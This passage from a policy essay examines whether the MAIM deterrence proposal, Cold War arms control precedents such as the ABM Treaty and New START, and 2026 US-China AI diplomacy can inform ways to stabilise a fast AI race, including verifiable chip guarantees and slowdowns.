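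He sees two weaknesses in this argument. Influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right projects and still not take them seriously. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than stealing a report on how well it works.

The need to observe also conflicts with the proposal's aim that companies protect their models from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and they count on this vulnerability to keep MAIM stable. It is hard to see how a company could keep everyone else out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. Inspections agreed to by both governments would avoid the conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues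 hope that AI systems could eventually carry them out without revealing secrets.

### Thresholds and escalation

Even a country that could see everything its rivals were doing would have to decide when to act. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a definite event, and the United States could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney collects answers to this objection, drawing partly on a response to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja. One is that an unclear limit can still deter. NATO has never said exactly which Russian drone it would shoot down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it knew NATO would do nothing. Another is that a country could show where its limit lies by starting with minor attacks and leaving time to negotiate before major ones.

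The comparison with NATO is reasonable. The argument about minor attacks is less convincing, because an attack can't warn a victim that doesn't recognize it as one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage of covert sabotage that the victim may not suspect anything, since training runs often go wrong by themselves. But to send a warning, the attacker has to act more openly and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

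Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the country threatened by an American project. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The result depends heavily on the estimates, since 80 per cent at each stage would give 51 per cent and 50 per cent would give 13 per cent.

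His estimate contradicts the claim that MAIM is already the normal state of affairs. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. He points out that China might hold back if it expected this, and that open attacks on American soil would be far outside what the two governments now consider acceptable.

### A short race or a long one

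Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wants to shorten the period in which governments can't tell whether a rival's AI is meant for attack or defence, because she expects them to assume the worst, whereas most of these arguments treat speed as the danger. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects advanced AI, once it arrives, to help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

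Soviet forces were badly exposed during the years in Kreps's example, so the history can't show whether the crises came from uncertainty or from vulnerability. Shortening the period of guesswork lowers the total risk only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. A 2 per cent yearly chance of war adds up to 33 per cent over twenty years. Over two years, the total would be lower as long as the yearly chance stayed below about 18 per cent. Kreps could therefore be right even if a fast race made each year several times as dangerous, but not if it made each year ten times as dangerous.

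Her argument also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She accepts that a country might put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing this information while its rival hid it, and that China in particular might prefer secrecy. Without disclosure, governments in a fast race would still be guessing at each other's progress, and they would have less time to correct a wrong guess.

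## Arms control: attempts to slow or limit new weapons

Governments could agree not to build some weapons if a fast arms race would leave them too little time to respond to each other's. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this with two weapons in talks that began in November 1969. They capped missile defences before either side had built many, but failed to limit multiple warheads, which the United States began to deploy in 1970.

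### Missile defences and multiple warheads

By 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, because the American Safeguard system was ahead of the Soviet system being built around Moscow. President Nixon's government also wanted limits on Soviet missiles, since the Soviet Union was adding silos by the hundred. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to settle both matters together, and they signed two agreements a year later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two countries reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

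In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads, verified by inspectors. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. The United States had been testing since 1968, so a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind, while the Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Neither side conceded much, and the first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service that June.

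Limits on missile defences were also easier to verify than limits on multiple warheads. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. In 1983 the United States spotted one that the Soviet Union was still building in a forbidden location near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take it down. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but flight tests were observable. A ban on multiple warheads would therefore have been easiest to check before either side had finished testing, and by 1970 that opportunity was closing.

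Putting several warheads on each missile makes it easier to attack silos. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. With one warhead per missile, it uses 2,000 missiles to destroy 1,000 and ends up worse off than its victim. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 200. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of its heaviest missiles, with ten warheads each, or almost three warheads for every American silo. A silo whose missile carries ten warheads is also a better target, because two of the attacker's warheads can destroy ten of the victim's.

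The Americans had developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed that reason, but the Americans had begun deploying the missiles two years earlier. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with multiple warheads would be like.

### Did the treaty only ratify a technical fact?

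A sceptic could argue that the superpowers gave up missile defence because it didn't work. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how decoys and high-altitude explosions could defeat it, and adding warheads cost less than intercepting them. Congress closed the one American site within months of its completion. The best evidence for this view is that the United States had built only 44 long-range interceptors by the time Glaser and Fetter counted them, even though it had left the treaty in 2002 and faced no legal limit.

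Governments often build weapons that don't work well. In 1969 the Senate let the Safeguard missile defence system go ahead by a single vote, and Nixon's plan allowed for up to twelve sites. Even a poor defence can alarm a rival, as the system around Moscow had helped to alarm the Americans. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also had some effect in the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted a space-based defence and Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading of the treaty.

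The treaty probably prevented a wasteful race, but it was easy to sign because neither side gave up a weapon it was sure it wanted. Multiple warheads worked, and the country that had them kept them. This precedent is discouraging because AI might make missile defences cheap and effective, which would remove the technical weakness that made a limit on them acceptable.

### From the ABM withdrawal to the end of New START

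President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, saying the country needed defences against small hostile states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented a new glide vehicle and the Poseidon torpedo as responses to the American withdrawal. The American Golden Dome programme now includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

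*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 ban on medium-range missiles. A banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one, the SS-25, but carried a different set of warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. American and Russian inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. These inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

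New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the main limits. The American government wanted a new agreement that would include China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have run out in August. That month the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp reported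 in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The text contains no limits or date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

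The Arms Control Association points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. It wants all five to freeze their long-range missiles and bombers and to add no warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could verify most of the freeze, but the warhead pledge would be hard to verify, as in 1970, because inspections have ended. The American Minuteman III carries one warhead today but was designed for three, so the United States could add warheads much faster than it could build silos.

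### The United States and China on AI

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American list, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, describes nearly the same plans but calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both lists mention the channel but give very little detail about how it would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

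The best-known commitment was only spoken. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

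| Subject | In writing | Only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both lists of September, with the next round due by or in November | Bessent expected it to cover the safety of advanced AI |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both lists of September | Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings |
| Military crisis communication | The Chinese list promises a memorandum "as soon as possible" | |
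| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Absent from the Shenzhen declaration | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed |
| AI "guardrails" | Absent from the Shenzhen declaration | Trump said he and Xi agreed they were good |
| Nuclear weapons | A dialogue on risks, with no date | Trump spoke of exploring arms reductions |

Bessent's version is broader than a November 2024 understanding in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the 2024 understanding. A phrase such as "always be involved" could cover anything from a commander who chooses each target to an officer who approves a list he has no time to read.

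Xi and Trump also disagree about whether to go further. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI safeguards during his visit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump rejected global regulation of AI again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments have published nothing that restricts a weapon, a sensor or an AI project.

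### Proposals for a period of fast progress

Past arms control treaties took from about one to nine years to negotiate. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years, the 1987 INF Treaty about six, and the first START treaty nine. New START took about a year, but it built on methods from earlier treaties. If AI made military research ten times faster, 25 years' worth of weapons development at the old rate would happen during two and a half years of talks. The times in the next table are rough estimates based on this record.

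| Proposal | What someone would have to verify | Time to arrange | The leading state's reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on threatening systems | The number of interceptors and tracking satellites, and what each satellite carries | 1 to 9 years | Its rival builds fewer missiles |
| Assurances built into AI chips | Chip designs, factories and the location of chips | A few years for a basic version, longer for one that rivals would trust | It keeps most of its lead and is less likely to be attacked |
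| Early warning of breakthroughs | Whether each side reports everything important | Months | Its rival is less likely to panic |
| Sharing of benefits and power | Whether the shared AI is as good as the leader's own | Years, mostly for the political terms | It avoids a war |
| Slower AI development | Computing power in every major country | Years | It gains time to make its own AI safe |
| Hardening one's own forces | Nothing | 3 months for decoys, 4 years or more for silos | It doesn't have to agree |

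Limits on threatening systems most closely resemble the ABM Treaty. Pimpale mentions caps on satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power a country uses for military research. Interceptors would be easiest to limit, because a useful shield requires launching thousands of them. Inspectors might still have to look inside satellites before launch, since an interceptor could pass for a communications satellite. Radar satellites are harder to limit, because farmers, shipping companies and armies buy the same images. To verify a ban on software that finds launchers in those images, inspectors would need access to the computers that run it.

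To provide access to the computers, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each advanced AI chip a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden work. Neither side would trust a processor that the other had designed alone, so the two sides could design it together, or each could supply one, with the device locking itself if the two processors disagreed.

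An international body would then have to watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If it tested one chip in 1,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. The larger batch is the relevant case for someone secretly training a new system. Stealing an existing model, however, might take only one compromised chip, which sampling would almost never find.

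Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such hardware might support. What they call a balance of power guarantee forbids any country from getting far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader go ahead but commits it not to undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. They think a treaty could restrict some known threats, such as advanced missile defence, without special chips. A promise about weapons that nobody has thought of yet would require monitoring a country's entire research effort. This would be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems did most of the research on monitored chips, but it would still be extremely intrusive.

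Early warning requires much less. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that it is time for AI arms control, partly because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness instead of limits. The US-China channel is one such measure, but it covers incidents. The published texts don't oblige a government to report a success, and a breakthrough in tracking submarines would frighten a rival more than most accidents would. The country in the lead would also be reluctant to announce a breakthrough, because its rival would then start on a countermeasure. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that a mutually trusted AI inspector could examine secret work and report only a few agreed facts, though it predicts that the danger will arrive before anyone trusts such a system enough.

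The same essay argues for sharing power as well as wealth, because many people and institutions value having a say for its own sake. The formal model of bargaining gives some idea of how much a leader would have to share. In the earlier example, war destroys a fifth of everything and the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 20 to 80 per cent. After the rise, the declining state can count on only 36 per cent of the benefits. To prevent war, this share would have to rise to 39 per cent if the rising state's climb takes five years, 51 per cent if it takes three, and 60 per cent if it takes one.

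The rising state would still gain from the deal. Even in the one-year case, it would receive 40 per cent of the benefits from the second year on, whereas an immediate war would get it only 16 per cent a year. But once it had risen, it could get 64 per cent by force, so the share it gives up has to be something it cannot take back. One of Aarne and Petrie's ideas meets this condition. The leader would install its best model on other countries' protected chips and would be unable to withdraw it. Those countries could use the model privately but not copy it. They would also need assurance that the leader hadn't kept a better model for itself.

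Slowing AI progress would help with more of these problems than any other proposal, but limiting computing power would slow only part of that progress. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, stopping the growth of computing power without restricting algorithms would cut the yearly improvement from about 13.5-fold to threefold. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need computers to test them.

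This also explains why *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown but raises concerns about a temporary pause. After a two-year halt in large training runs, developers could have algorithms nine times as efficient, and the first new systems might represent several years' progress at once. Some countries might also work in secret during the pause. A pause could still be worthwhile if leaders used it to reach an understanding.

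Hardening is the most dependable of the six because a threatened government can protect its own forces without anyone's permission. But Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would work only until the rival's AI reversed the cost-exchange ratio. Hardening and negotiation can also conflict. Extra silos and missiles protect a lagging state, but its rival may see them as a reason to reject limits. Decoys, buried cables and quieter submarines are less provocative.

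### What a leader would gain

Pimpale raises the main objection to all of the negotiated proposals, which is that a state with a large lead in AI has no incentive to join a treaty that helps only the state behind it. He thinks arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. The talks of 1969 to 1972 largely support his view. The United States was ahead in both missile defense and multiple-warhead missiles. It gave up missile defense, which the Soviet Union could easily defeat, and kept multiple-warhead missiles, which gave it a real advantage.

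The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on missiles larger than any the Americans had, and by the late 1970s American strategists worried that their own silos were vulnerable. A ban on multiple warheads in 1970 would have protected the United States as well as the Soviet Union. American officials knew the Soviet Union would probably catch up, but they gave more weight to the advantage they would have until then.

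The leading country therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits if it expects its lead to be short, isn't sure of keeping it, or thinks its rival might respond to falling behind with sabotage, an attack or a hair-trigger launch policy. These reasons are fairly strong while the American lead over China is a matter of months. They would weaken if one country pulled years ahead and could protect its data centres, and the objection would then probably be right.

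Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep advancing. A lagging state may want a balance of power guarantee early on, while it still has military and economic influence, because it will have little left to bargain with by the time an unforeseen weapon appears. Fearon's commitment problem applies here too, though to a treaty rather than a promise.

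In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

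Waiting for that is risky if AI advances quickly. The Soviet Union took about twenty years after Hiroshima to build the forces that made the superpowers equally vulnerable, and a country that fell behind in a much faster race might never do the same. An agreement would be easiest to negotiate while neither government knows which will be ahead, but as of 2026 the American president rejects global regulation of AI, and the two countries have agreed only to talk.
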